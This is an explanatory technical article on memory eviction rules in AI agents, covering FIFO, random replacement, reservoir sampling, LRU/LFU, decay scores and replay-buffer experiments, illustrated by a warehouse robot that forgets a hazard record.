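# Memory eviction policies in agents and their effect on world models and behaviour

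## What a bounded memory holds and what eviction does

An agent, in artificial intelligence, is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. Most agents store some of their experience, because a single observation rarely contains enough information to act well. Storage is finite, so an agent must eventually delete something, and a memory eviction policy is the rule for choosing what to delete. An agent can learn from, plan with or look up only the experience it still has, so deleting some of it to save space can change where a robot drives or which command a software assistant runs.

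Suppose a warehouse delivery robot has a memory store with a capacity of a thousand records. A record is one stored item of experience, such as "at junction 4, turned left, reached aisle 7." Each delivery is one episode, a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end, and adds about fifty records. During one delivery, the floor of the east corridor collapses under the robot. This leaves a single hazard record, a record of a state or an action leading to serious harm. If the robot discards its oldest record whenever it needs room, the hazard record lasts about twenty more deliveries, and after that the store contains nothing about the floor.

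Eviction means removing a record to keep the memory within capacity, so that the agent can no longer sample or retrieve it. Choosing which records to evict also determines which are retained.

### Three kinds of store

The replay buffer is used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play video games and stored every step as a transition, eₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁), which records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Training drew random batches of 32 from the million most recent frames. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains that mixing old and new steps breaks the correlation between consecutive ones, and that replay lets a rare experience contribute to more than one update. The second benefit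 lasts only while the buffer still holds that experience. Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, describes the usual buffer as a first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue in which new transitions overwrite the oldest once it is full. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their buffer "does not differentiate important transitions", so it treats the collapsing floor the same as an uneventful left turn.

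A state graph stores experience as nodes and edges. In *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are events, entities or observations, and the edges are relations between them, including one state leading to another. For the robot, nodes would be places and edges the moves between them, with one edge running from the east corridor to "fallen". Evicting a node also removes its edges, so a single eviction can remove the only known route between two halves of the warehouse. State graphs and replay buffers overlap, since Yang and colleagues treat a plain buffer as a graph whose nodes form a chain.

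The third kind is the memory of a language-model agent, a system that acts by generating text and calling software tools. Its immediate store is the context window, the text the model can process at once, which is limited to a certain number of tokens (words or fragments of words). A record may be an earlier turn of a conversation, the output of a tool, an observed fact or a note on a past task. Many systems add a searchable store outside the window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes one such system, MemGPT, which moves records between the window and two outside stores much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk. Eviction removes a record from one particular store, so the agent loses the information only if no other copy exists or the agent can't find one.

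### Two senses of "world model"

A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict what its environment contains and how it responds. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. A neural network trained on the agent's records can serve as this function, storing what it learned in a fixed number of weights. A replay buffer, which stores the records themselves, can also do so for the states and actions it contains. It returns the recorded outcome, which may be indistinguishable from the output of an accurate deterministic model. If a network matched every observed transition perfectly and the agent queried it only at observed states, it would yield the same learning updates as the buffer.

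Outside the observed states the two part. The buffer has no answer there, while the network will produce one, right or wrong.

They also respond differently to eviction. With a replay buffer, van Hasselt and colleagues write, "any transitions we replace are forgotten completely". A trained network still carries the effect of an evicted record, though further training no longer refreshes that effect. A robot that consults its records directly loses its record of the collapsing floor as soon as it is evicted, while one that relies on a network may go on predicting danger for a while.

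Du compares an agent's memory to a belief state, a running summary of a world the agent cannot fully observe. On that reading, eviction changes the agent's beliefs about the warehouse without any new evidence.

### Four other ways to lose the floor

If the robot drives into the east corridor a second time, eviction is only one possible cause, and the remedy depends on the actual cause.

Perhaps the robot never wrote the record. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats memory formation as a separate, selective step that extracts what looks useful instead of storing the whole history. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WebCoach, a web-browsing system that writes an episode to long-term memory only once it is complete, to keep out half-finished attempts. A robot that followed this rule would store a delivery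 that ended in a hole only if it counted that episode as complete. Otherwise, no eviction rule could help, because there would be no record to retain.

The robot may also have failed to retrieve a record that is still in the store. Retrieval means choosing which of the retained records to use for the present decision. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) presents a system that separates retention from retrieval. It keeps the whole history in an archive and selects up to 2,048 tokens for each question. The system leaves out a person's former employer when the question is about their current job, but can include it when the question is about the past. Other systems mark a record as outdated and leave it in place, which the survey *Deep Research* (2025) calls non-destructive forgetting. In a replay buffer, the counterpart of retrieval is sampling, and Fujita points out that random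 draws can miss some transitions altogether. A better query or sampling scheme can recover a record that was missed, but not one that was evicted.

The third possibility is that a summary has replaced the record. Compaction means replacing the older part of a language model's context with a shorter version, usually a summary. *ScrapMem* (2026) distinguishes this from eviction. Eviction makes a memory unavailable, while summarising substitutes a generated abstraction whose omissions may be hard to inspect. "Some delays on the east side" is still a record of the east corridor, but it is too vague to be useful. Du describes a hypothetical assistant that handles fifty exchanges a day and summarises its history repeatedly over a week. An instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly", may survive the first summary and be gone by the third. Du says the example mirrors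 problems reported in deployed assistants. If no other copy of the original text exists, compaction in effect evicts the old record and writes a new one.

Last comes catastrophic forgetting, which happens in a network's weights and not in a store. Training on new data can badly damage what a network had learned from old data, an effect that *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces back to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the mechanism. Write L₁ for the network's error on the old task, L₂ for its error on the new one, θ for the weights and η for the size of a training step. Each step is then

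θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L₂(θₜ)

The update lowers L₂. Nothing in it refers to L₁, which is free to rise, and over many steps may rise a great deal.

Sources disagree about whether the damage is permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the old knowledge is destroyed and only retraining can restore it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites experiments in which rewording the prompt or training briefly on a few old examples restored lost abilities in some cases. If those results are right, the first claim does not hold in general, and a drop in performance is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

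Eviction is distinct from catastrophic forgetting but can lead to it. Replaying old records alongside new ones is a standard way to protect a model's weights from forgetting, but it stops working if eviction leaves too few samples from past tasks in the buffer. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this dependence on stored samples as the main limit of replay methods. *DYNA* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving the language model's weights unchanged and storing new information in an external graph, though a graph of limited size would still need an eviction rule.

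### From eviction to behaviour and back

Du writes the life of an agent with memory as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the agent's policy π picks an action a based on the current input x, what R retrieves from memory M, and the goals g. In the second, U computes the next memory state from the current one, the input, the action, the feedback o and the reward r. Eviction happens inside U. Memory therefore affects the agent's action, which in turn affects what memory holds at the next step.

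The robot example shows how this can backfire. After the robot falls, it writes the hazard record and starts taking the long way round. Every delivery now adds fifty records about the long way and none about the east corridor, because the robot no longer goes there, so nothing renews the warning. The store is full, and each new record pushes out an old one. After twenty deliveries the hazard record is evicted, and the world model (here the records themselves) contains no reason to avoid the shortest route. The robot takes it. If the floor is still weak, the robot falls again and writes a new hazard record, and the cycle repeats.

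Reinforcement-learning researchers noticed early that an agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a game player whose best action is to move left. Its training data then come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the best action switches to the right, so do the data. They used a replay buffer partly to damp these swings, since it averages over many past behaviours, though only those whose data it still holds.

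Keeping a bad record can also make an error reinforce itself. Du notes that an agent that wrongly concludes a service always fails will stop calling it, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Wrongly keeping a record and wrongly evicting one are both hard to notice. A wrong eviction raises no error message, and the agent acts only a little worse than it might have.

### Why agents evict at all

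The most obvious reason to evict memories is to limit resource use. If nothing leaves a replay buffer, its memory use grows without bound. In language-model agents, memory also uses tokens and adds delay. According to Du, a retrieval pipeline can easily add 200 to 500 milliseconds.

A large store can also make an agent worse at finding what it needs. Hu and colleagues list noise, slower retrieval and interference from outdated knowledge among the effects of unlimited accumulation. Huang and colleagues write that an agent can overload its context by retrieving too much, or miss history it needs by retrieving too little.

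A memory can also hold stale records, which were true when the agent stored them but no longer are. Du gives the example of an assistant that sends a birthday card to the user's former partner at an old address. The robot's hazard record also becomes stale once builders repair the east corridor. Deleting the record would have been dangerous before the repair, but it now helps because it saves the robot an unnecessary detour on every trip.

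The remaining reason to delete memories is privacy. Huang and colleagues report that attackers can extract personal data from an agent's memory, and users need a way to have such data deleted. Some designs don't allow this. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests to forget made in ordinary conversation and found that one system, A-MEM, could overwrite notes but not delete them.

Cost and noise depend on how much the store holds, while staleness and privacy depend on what a particular record contains. A rule that acts only when the store is full therefore addresses cost and noise directly, but removes stale or private records only by chance. An old address, for example, stays until the rule happens to select it. Deleting too eagerly also causes problems, and *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible.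 According to Hu and colleagues, many systems avoid outright deletion where storage is cheap.

### The families of rules

Hu and colleagues sort forgetting rules by time, by frequency of access and by importance. They file random replacement under time and the merging of similar records under importance. Both behave differently enough from their neighbours to stand alone, which makes five families:

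- **By age:** evict the oldest record, as FIFO buffers do and as MemGPT does with the earliest messages when its context overflows.
- **By use:** evict the record used least recently (LRU) or least often (LFU).
- **At random:** let chance decide, either among the records now in the store or, in reservoir sampling, so that every record seen so far is equally likely to be there.
- **By score:** evict the record with the lowest estimated value, which may come from a formula combining age and use or from a language model's judgement.
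- **By similarity:** find the records that most resemble one another and merge them or drop the surplus.

Each family gives a record a different survival probability, the chance that it is still in the store at a given later time. Hu and colleagues warn that rules such as LRU may remove knowledge that an agent seldom consults but needs for a correct decision. The robot's record of the collapsing floor stays in use if the planner checks it each time it rejects the east corridor. If the planner simply repeats yesterday's safe route, the record goes unread and LRU can evict it.

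## How each eviction rule changes what remains

A short calculation gives a record's probability of survival under most eviction rules. The calculation assumes that the store is full, with capacity N, and that the agent writes one record to it at every step. The number of records that have arrived since a given record is k.

### Age and chance

Under FIFO, a memory k steps old has a survival probability of 1 if k is less than N, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore has a complete record of its last N steps and nothing earlier.

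Random replacement writes each new record over a randomly chosen old one. A given record escapes one such write with probability 1 − 1/N. The draws are independent, so after k writes it survives with probability

(1 − 1/N)^k ≈ e^(−k/N)

Under random replacement, a record in a store of N records lasts N writes on average, the same as under FIFO, but individual lifetimes vary widely. After N writes, when FIFO would evict a record, random replacement has removed 63% of the records written around the same time, while about 5% last at least three times as long. Aggarwal (2006), in *On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution*, calls this decay memoryless, because a record's age does not affect how much longer it will last.

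Aggarwal also considers a store that admits only a fraction p of new records. The survival probability is then p(1 − p/N)^k. Fewer records are admitted, but those that are stay longer because new records replace them less often.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling lowers the admission rate as the agent's history grows. Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), credits the basic version, Algorithm R, to Alan Waterman. Vitter wanted a fair sample from a magnetic tape of unknown length, and an agent that doesn't know how long it will run is in much the same position. The algorithm is short:

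1. Put the first N records in the store, one to a slot.
2. When record number n arrives, with n greater than N, draw a whole number j at random from 1 to n.
3. If j is at most N, write the new record over the one in slot j. Otherwise discard the new record.

Kobayashi (2025), in *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling*, derives the survival probability step by step. Take record number i, arriving after the store has filled. It enters with probability N/i. When a later record m arrives, it enters with probability N/m and lands on any particular slot with probability 1/N, so it evicts our record with probability 1/m. Our record therefore survives that step with probability (m − 1)/m. Multiplying these together up to the n-th record gives

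(N/i) × i/(i+1) × (i+1)/(i+2) × … × (n−1)/n = N/n

Everything in the middle cancels, including i. The first record and the latest one are equally likely to be in the store.

The drawback is that the buffer gradually stops storing new data, as Kobayashi points out. With a capacity of 10,000, it rejects 90% of new records at step 100,000 and 99% at step 1,000,000. A robot that first encounters a weak floor that late will most likely keep no record of it.

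### Ten early falls

In this example, the warehouse robot can store 10,000 records. In its first 20,000 steps, it encounters weak floors ten times and writes a hazard record each time. It then learns to avoid them and has no further encounters. The number of those ten records it still has at step 100,000 depends on the eviction rule.

At step 100,000, the FIFO store holds only records from steps 90,001 to 100,000, so it has no hazard records. The last one was evicted by step 30,000 at the latest. Under random replacement, every hazard record has been through at least 80,000 later writes, so each survives with probability of at most e^(−8), or about 0.0003. Reservoir sampling keeps each record with probability 10,000/100,000 = 0.1. It therefore keeps one of the ten hazard records on average, but the chance that it keeps none is about 0.9^10 = 0.35. By step 1,000,000, each record's chance of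 remaining falls to 0.01, and the chance that none remain rises to 0.90.

A reserved quota sets aside ten slots only for hazard records. All ten records stay in memory for as long as the robot runs, provided the robot recognises each hazard when it writes the record.

| Rule | Survival probability | Hazard records expected at step 100,000 | Chance of none at step 100,000 | Chance of none at step 1,000,000 |
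|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 1 until N newer records arrive, then 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random replacement | (1 − 1/N)^k | at most 0.003 | at least 0.997 | almost exactly 1 |
| Reservoir sampling | N/n | 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Quota of ten | 1 for these ten records | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Partial admission helps a little. For a hazard record written at step 20,000, the best constant admission rate is one in eight, which gives a survival probability of 0.046 at step 100,000. That is less than half the probability under reservoir sampling, and to choose this rate the designer must know in advance how long the record needs to last.

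Now suppose the robot never learns to avoid weak floors and keeps meeting one every 10,000 steps on average. A FIFO store holds the latest 10,000 records, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a hazard record. The expected number of hazard records is one, and the probability of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. Both figures are the same for a reservoir of 10,000 records, because it samples evenly from the whole history and hazards are equally common throughout. The two stores differ only in the age of their records, which matters if the records may be stale.

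The choice between FIFO and reservoir sampling affects how many hazard records remain when the rate of encounters changes. That rate falls for any agent that learns from its accidents, but it can also rise. If the floors are sound for 990,000 steps and the robot then falls ten times in the next 10,000, FIFO still has all ten records at step 1,000,000, while reservoir sampling has a 90% chance of having none. Aggarwal gives a similar example from data streams: after a year of sampling, only about 0.01% of an unbiased sample comes from the past hour.

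The term "unbiased" can mislead because it describes an average over many robots. In the first example, hazards made up 10 of the robot's first 100,000 records, and they make up the same share of the reservoir on average. But about 350 out of a thousand robots with this history would have no hazard record, and a world model trained only on one of their stores would have no evidence that floors can give way.

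Reweighting doesn't solve this. Aggarwal describes the standard correction, which counts each surviving record 1/p times, where p is its survival probability. The estimate is right on average, but each record adds to its variance in proportion to 1/p − 1. In the reservoir at step 100,000, each surviving hazard record counts as ten, so the estimated number of falls averages ten with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The variance is much larger under random replacement. If all ten falls came at step 20,000, each surviving record counts as roughly 3,000 falls. About 997 robots in a thousand then estimate that they have never fallen, and about three estimate 3,000 falls, though the average is still ten. Under FIFO, p is zero for these records, so none remain to reweight.

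### Evicting by use

Which records LRU and LFU evict depends on how the agent uses them. Under LRU, a record that the agent never retrieves stays for at most N steps, no longer than it would under FIFO. It leaves sooner if the agent keeps retrieving older records, because each retrieval makes an older record count as more recently used.

For records that do get used, the theory comes from caching, in which a computer keeps copies of popular items close at hand to avoid fetching them from slower storage. A request for an item in the cache is a hit, and any other request is a miss. *Computing the Hit Rate of Similarity Caching* (2022) sets out the usual approximation for LRU. Every item lasts the same time T in the cache after its last request. If requests for an item arrive at random at an average rate λ, the next one comes in time with probability

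h = 1 − e^(−λT)

This is also the fraction of time the item spends in the cache. The fractions for all the items must add up to the capacity, N, which determines T. *An Overview of Analysis Methods and Evaluation Results for Caching Strategies* (2023) puts the approximation's largest error at under 1% for caches of ten items or more.

After a miss, a cache can fetch the item again. An agent that has evicted its only copy of a record has nowhere to fetch it from, so the record is lost permanently the first time it goes unused for longer than T. Suppose the robot consults a hazard record once every 5,000 steps on average, and T is 10,000 steps. A cache would hold the item 86% of the time. In the robot's store, the record has an 86% chance of surviving each gap between uses, but only a 23% chance of surviving ten in a row.

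Under LFU, a new hazard record starts with a read count of zero, so it is at risk of eviction until the agent first reads it. A record with forty reads can stay for a very long time without being read again, because LFU doesn't discount old use. This helps preserve hazard records that the agent consulted often at first and then stopped needing, but it preserves stale records with high counts equally well.

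### When LRU is the best rule

With perfect foresight, the best rule for a cache is to evict the item whose next request is furthest away. LRU evicts the item unused for longest, on the assumption that this is the same item. In *Optimal Eviction Policies for Stochastic Address Traces*, Bilardi and Versaci (2011) let s(j) be the probability that the next request is for the j-th most recently used item. They prove that if s(j) never rises as j grows, so that items unused for longer are never more likely to be requested next, LRU minimises the expected number of misses over any number of steps, whatever the cache held at the start. If s(j) never falls as j grows, the cache should instead evict the most recently used item.

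*Optimal local storage policy based on stochastic intensities* (Carrasco, Ferragut and Paganini, 2024) starts from a more general rule. When requests for different items are independent, the best policy without foresight is to keep the N items most likely to be requested right now. The pattern of requests determines which familiar rule comes closest to this. If requests come in bursts, an item's chance of being requested jumps after each request and then decays, which suits LRU. If each item has a constant request rate, the best store is a fixed set of the most popular items, and LFU converges to it. If requests come at regular intervals, as for a robot's record of a fire door it checks once a month, the chance rises with time since the last request, and LRU tends to discard the item just as it is becoming due. Where items differ in size, *A New Upper Bound on Cache Hit Probability for Non-anticipative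 Caching Policies* (2021) ranks them by current chance of request divided by size, which would carry over to stores whose capacity is measured in tokens.

LRU has a good record in ordinary computing, where programs tend to return to what they have just used. Bilardi and Versaci report that in practical applications it typically has around twice as many misses as the rule with perfect foresight, and seldom more than four times as many. It is a reasonable choice for an agent's routine records.

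Hazard records don't meet the condition. A weak floor doesn't get stronger because the robot hasn't consulted the record lately, so time since last use is poor evidence of whether the record still matters. The measure of success is also wrong for hazard records, because Bilardi and Versaci count every miss equally. Suppose the robot has a 0.2 probability of needing a shortcut record on its next delivery, and would lose a minute without it. It has a 0.001 probability of needing a hazard record, and would lose 10,000 minutes of work without it. The expected loss is 0.2 minutes from evicting the shortcut record and 10 minutes, fifty times as much, from evicting the hazard record. A rule that ranks records by their chance of use would still evict the hazard record first.

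This comparison covers only one delivery. A cache miss causes a delay only once, but a robot without the hazard record runs the same risk on every later delivery until it learns of the danger again, perhaps by falling. An agent with a complete archive outside the store, like the system that Li and Li built, is more like a cache because it can retrieve what was evicted, though it still has to know that there is something to look for.

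### Decay and mixed scores

Many memory systems for language-model agents give each record a strength that fades with time and recovers with use. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, takes the formula from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on human forgetting. A record's retention at time t after its last use is

R = e^(−t/S)

where the strength S is a weighted sum of importance, the number of confirmations, emotional salience and the logarithm of one plus the number of accesses, subject to a minimum. As R falls, the system is designed to store the record's embedding (the list of numbers it uses for similarity search) at lower and lower precision. At R = 0.05 it treats the record as forgotten. A trust score for the source also affects the rate, and a record from a wholly untrusted source fades three times as fast. A warning passed on by an unfamiliar agent could be among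 the first to go.

Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts for 30 days. Facts accessed daily reached an average strength of 11.28, with a half-life of 7.8 hours. Facts accessed every three days had a half-life of 4.6 hours. Those accessed once, on the first day, had a half-life of 1.2 hours, and the system had deleted them by day 30.

These retention times are short for records that are rarely needed. Retention falls to the 0.05 threshold after about three times S, or 20 hours for the facts accessed every three days. A store that deleted records at that threshold would lose those facts well before the next access at 72 hours. They appear to survive in the simulation because it measured retention 12 hours after an access, when it was 0.165. A hazard record would need a strength of around 2,900 to stay above the threshold for a year without being read.

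*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a Weibull curve as an alternative to the exponential. Its formula is e^(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the last successful retrieval, η sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. With κ = 1 the curve is exponential, and less than 1% remains at t = 5η. With κ = 0.5 it falls faster at first and then flattens, so 11% remains at the same point. Decay can also lower the weight of old memories without deleting them, as in MAICC, a system described by Hu and colleagues.

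Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, apply decay to the evidence behind a belief. Their agent keeps two counts for each proposition, one of supporting observations and one of contrary ones. At every step it multiplies both by a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, and adds any new observation. If one observation arrives per step, the total settles where the loss from decay equals the gain:

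effective sample size = 1/(1 − γ)

Under decay with a forgetting factor of γ, the agent behaves as if it had 1/(1 − γ) observations, which is 1,000 for γ = 0.999 and 20 for γ = 0.95. In simulations where the truth values of the propositions flipped halfway through, the agent with the shorter memory adapted quickly but was noisier throughout. The same formula applies to random replacement in a memory of N items, where the forgetting factor is 1 − 1/N and the effective sample size is therefore N.

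When a proposition's effective sample size falls below a threshold, the agent evicts it and falls back on what its language model learned in pretraining. For example, a robot might believe the east corridor is unsafe and stop going there. If the threshold is one observation, the belief's effective sample size takes about 6,900 steps to decay to it from 1,000, or about 58 steps from 20 at a faster decay rate. The estimated danger doesn't change during this time, because the counts of safe and unsafe outcomes shrink by the same factor. Eviction then abruptly replaces that estimate with the language model's general guess about corridors.

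Mixed scores combine recency, use and importance, and their effect on a hazard record depends on how importance enters the formula. If the terms are added, a large enough importance term can outweigh any routine record's recency and use, and the hazard record stays indefinitely. If importance is multiplied by an exponential decay, it only delays eviction. A record a thousand times as important as a fresh routine record scores below it after about 6.9 (ln 1,000) time constants of the decay. In Bhardwaj's formula, importance adds to S, which lengthens the record's life but doesn't make it permanent.

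*MemDecay* (2026) traces one such mixture to Greedy-Dual-Size-Frequency, a web caching rule that combined the value of a class of items with an ageing term. The paper adapts the idea to the intermediate results that a language model keeps for each token in its context, with a separate decay rate for each region of the prompt. A designer could similarly give hazard records their own class with almost no decay, which would come close to a reserved quota. All of these scores need an estimate of importance, and replay buffers often use prediction error.

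### How use-based rules reinforce themselves

A rule based on use treats retrieval as evidence that a record is valuable. But the agent can't retrieve an evicted record, so that record can't gain new evidence of its value. A cache corrects a mistaken eviction at the next request by fetching the item again from its source, but an agent without another copy may find nothing or retrieve a less relevant record. The rule then counts that retrieval as evidence that the less relevant record is valuable.

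Small early differences can grow in the same way. In Bhardwaj's system, five accesses raise a fact's half-life from 1.2 hours to 3.8 hours. If two records are equally useful but one happens to match the first few queries, that record lasts about three times as long and so has more chances to match later queries. The gap widens further if the agent also favours recently used records when retrieving.

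Retrieval errors make LRU more likely to evict a record that the robot still needs. Suppose the robot needs the hazard record once every 5,000 steps on average, with T at 10,000 steps, but the search finds it only half the time. A failed search doesn't reset the record's time since last use, so the average gap between uses doubles, and the chance that a gap outlasts T rises from 14% to 37%.

Hazard records are especially likely to be evicted, since a robot that has settled on a safe route may stop reading them. Their access counts then reflect the robot's habits rather than the state of the floor. *MemDecay* cites recent work that reduces the precision of doubtful entries before removing them, on the grounds that their value can change and eviction is final. This gives the robot more time to retrieve a record, but one that stays unread is still eventually evicted.

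The loss is also hard to see afterwards. A designer who inspects the store will find that the agent uses most of its records, because the rule has already removed the unused ones.

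## Which experiences replay buffers keep

A replay buffer affects behaviour indirectly, through the network that trains on it. When the warehouse robot reaches the junction, it uses this network to rate each possible turn instead of looking up the stored experience of the collapsing floor. The rating of the east corridor depends on how often and how recently the network trained on the fall.

### How a value-learning agent uses its buffer

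The agent that Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games, known as a deep Q-network (DQN), learns a function Q(s, a). This is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Learning repeats five steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, or now and then a random one, to explore.
2. It writes the transition (s, a, r, s′) to the FIFO buffer, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes as a circular buffer.
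3. At fixed intervals, it draws a batch of transitions at random, each equally likely.
4. For each one it computes the prediction error, or temporal-difference error, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The maximum is over the actions a′ possible in the next situation, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to make δ² smaller.

*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of DQN that samples 32 transitions every four steps, an average of eight per step. Under FIFO, the network trains on each transition eight times on average before the buffer evicts it, whatever the buffer's capacity. A larger buffer spreads those eight uses over a longer period.

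The penalty for a fall also has to influence an earlier decision. Suppose the robot turns into the east corridor and falls at the next step, with no chance to turn back. The turn itself brings no penalty, but its value drops because its target includes the network's estimate for the corridor, which training on the hazard record has lowered. If the buffer evicts the hazard record, training on the turn still uses that estimate, but nothing corrects the estimate if it drifts upwards.

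### Retention and sampling are separate choices

*Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (De Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes choosing which experiences to sample from a replay buffer, which depends on what the network can learn most from now, from choosing which to keep, which depends on what it will need later.

Prioritised experience replay changes only the sampling. It gives each record a priority pᵢ, usually the size of its prediction error plus a small constant, and draws it with probability

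P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

With α = 0, every record is equally likely to be sampled, and a larger α makes surprising records more likely. Because this over-represents them, the method usually gives each of their updates a smaller weight. The buffer is still FIFO, so even a hazard record with the highest priority is evicted once N newer records have arrived.

### Age, surprise and exploration

De Bruin and colleagues tested three stand-ins for a record's future usefulness: age, surprise and exploration. For age, they used either FIFO or reservoir sampling. For surprise, the buffer was more likely to evict records with a small prediction error. For exploration, it was more likely to evict records in which the agent had deviated least from its usual action. Their agents used an actor-critic method, which trains a second network to choose the actions, but wrote and sampled records much as DQN does.

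In one simulated task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it using a weak motor. In the other, it had to position a steel ball on a track using four electromagnets. The limited buffers held 10,000 records, or 50 episodes. The agents reduced exploration to a tenth of its initial strength by episode 500.

On the pendulum, FIFO did much worse than keeping every experience and sampling by surprise. The motor can swing the pendulum up in either direction, and the agent learned both during early exploration. As the agent came to prefer one direction, the buffer filled with experiences of it and the network forgot the other. When the preference later switched, the agent had to rely on estimates that had not been trained for a long time, and in the run that de Bruin and colleagues illustrate, it eventually could no longer balance the pendulum. A reservoir of 10,000 records was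 as effective at preventing this as a buffer that kept everything.

On the magnet task the order reversed, and a small FIFO buffer beat every other method. The magnetic force changes sharply with position, so the network has to be very accurate in the places the ball currently visits, and fitting old records from elsewhere uses up some of its limited capacity. Even a network with about 40 times as many weights did worse when trained on the full history than the small one did when trained on recent data. When the researchers raised the control rate from 50 to 200 decisions per second, FIFO went from best to worst on the same task.

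In six further robot simulations, keeping surprising experiences gave the best or nearly the best peak performance. The best result in each simulation came from a buffer smaller than the full history. These simulations had no sensor noise and the agents never reduced their exploration, so the conditions that had caused trouble on the pendulum were absent. Peak performance also doesn't measure whether an agent later loses a skill it has learned.

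De Bruin and colleagues concluded that no available method works in all situations. They suggest sampling experiences by surprise but choosing which to keep by something more stable. One candidate is how exploratory the action was, which is fixed when the agent records the experience. A buffer using this criterion would keep the record of a fall during an unusual manoeuvre, but would soon discard one of a fall on the robot's normal route.

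### Keeping records of earlier tasks

An agent that learns several tasks in sequence faces a similar problem, because each new task pushes the records of earlier ones out of a FIFO buffer. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, added a long-term store beside a small FIFO buffer and compared four rules for filling it:

- **Surprise:** keep the records with the largest prediction error.
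- **Reward:** keep those with the largest total future reward or penalty.
- **Distribution matching:** give each record a random number and keep the highest, which amounts to reservoir sampling.
- **Coverage:** evict the records with the most close neighbours in the store.

A simulated car learned to handle five road junctions in turn, with 10,000 training records for each. With a FIFO buffer of 1,000 records, it forgot earlier junctions, and training on a six-lane crossing lowered its success rate on all the single-lane ones. Adding a long-term store filled by surprise or reward didn't prevent this. Filling the store by distribution matching or coverage did, and the car performed almost as well as with a buffer of unlimited size. Distribution matching worked slightly better than coverage.

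Isele and Cosgun think selecting experiences by surprise failed because a large error marks something the network has not learned, while the store is meant to protect what it has learned. Keeping the experiences with the smallest errors also did badly in exploratory tests. They think selecting by reward failed because the store lacked the ordinary steps that lead up to a reward. However, selecting by surprise worked fairly well when they switched to classifying handwritten digits.

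Coverage did best when the car had much more training on one task than the other. The car trained on 2,000 records of a right turn and then 25,000 of the six-lane crossing. A random sample of that history would contain only about 7% right turns, but coverage kept more of them, and the car remembered the right turn better. This is the closest of these experiments to the case of a rare hazard, but the researchers counted both collisions and timeouts as failures, so the results don't show which rule made the car safer. Coverage could also miss a rare hazard if distance is based only on location, because a fall in a corridor the robot has crossed 500 times would have many neighbours and look redundant.

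In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) tested how small a reservoir can be. Their agent cycled through three tasks in a simulated 3D world for 900 million frames. It trained on an even mix of new and stored experience, with an extra penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour on the stored experience. The scores below are average rewards over all of training.

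| Training | Finding objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| In sequence, without replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Reservoir of 450 million frames | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| Reservoir of 50 million frames | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| Reservoir of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

Rolnick and colleagues found that a buffer holding about one frame in 180 did almost as well as one holding half the frames. They saw slightly more forgetting with the smallest buffer, perhaps because the network trained too often on the same few examples.

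A small random sample can preserve a common skill but lose rare dangerous events. These results concern whole tasks, each of which supplied about a third of the data, so even the smallest reservoir held well over a million frames of each. If ten separate falls had occurred in the 900 million frames, that reservoir would have had only a 5% chance of containing any of them.

Pairing a reservoir with a FIFO buffer remains in use. *ARROW* (2026) divides its capacity equally between the two to train a world model.

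### How large the buffer should be

For years, most researchers copied DQN's buffer capacity of one million transitions. Zhang and Sutton (2017) questioned this habit in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*. They found that agents are quite sensitive to buffer size when experience replay is isolated from the complex systems that can hide this effect. One danger of a large buffer is that the agent may not sample the newest transition for a long time. Their remedy, combined experience replay, adds the latest transition to every batch, as *Advances in Experience Replay* (2018) explains. A robot that falls will therefore train on the fall at least once, immediately afterwards, but the method doesn't change how long the buffer keeps that transition.

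According to *Endpoint Replay* (2026), research since then has almost always favoured large buffers for performance, with some exceptions. Size is not decisive, though, because the paper's own compressed buffer performed comparably to one 50 times larger in a simulated pinball game.

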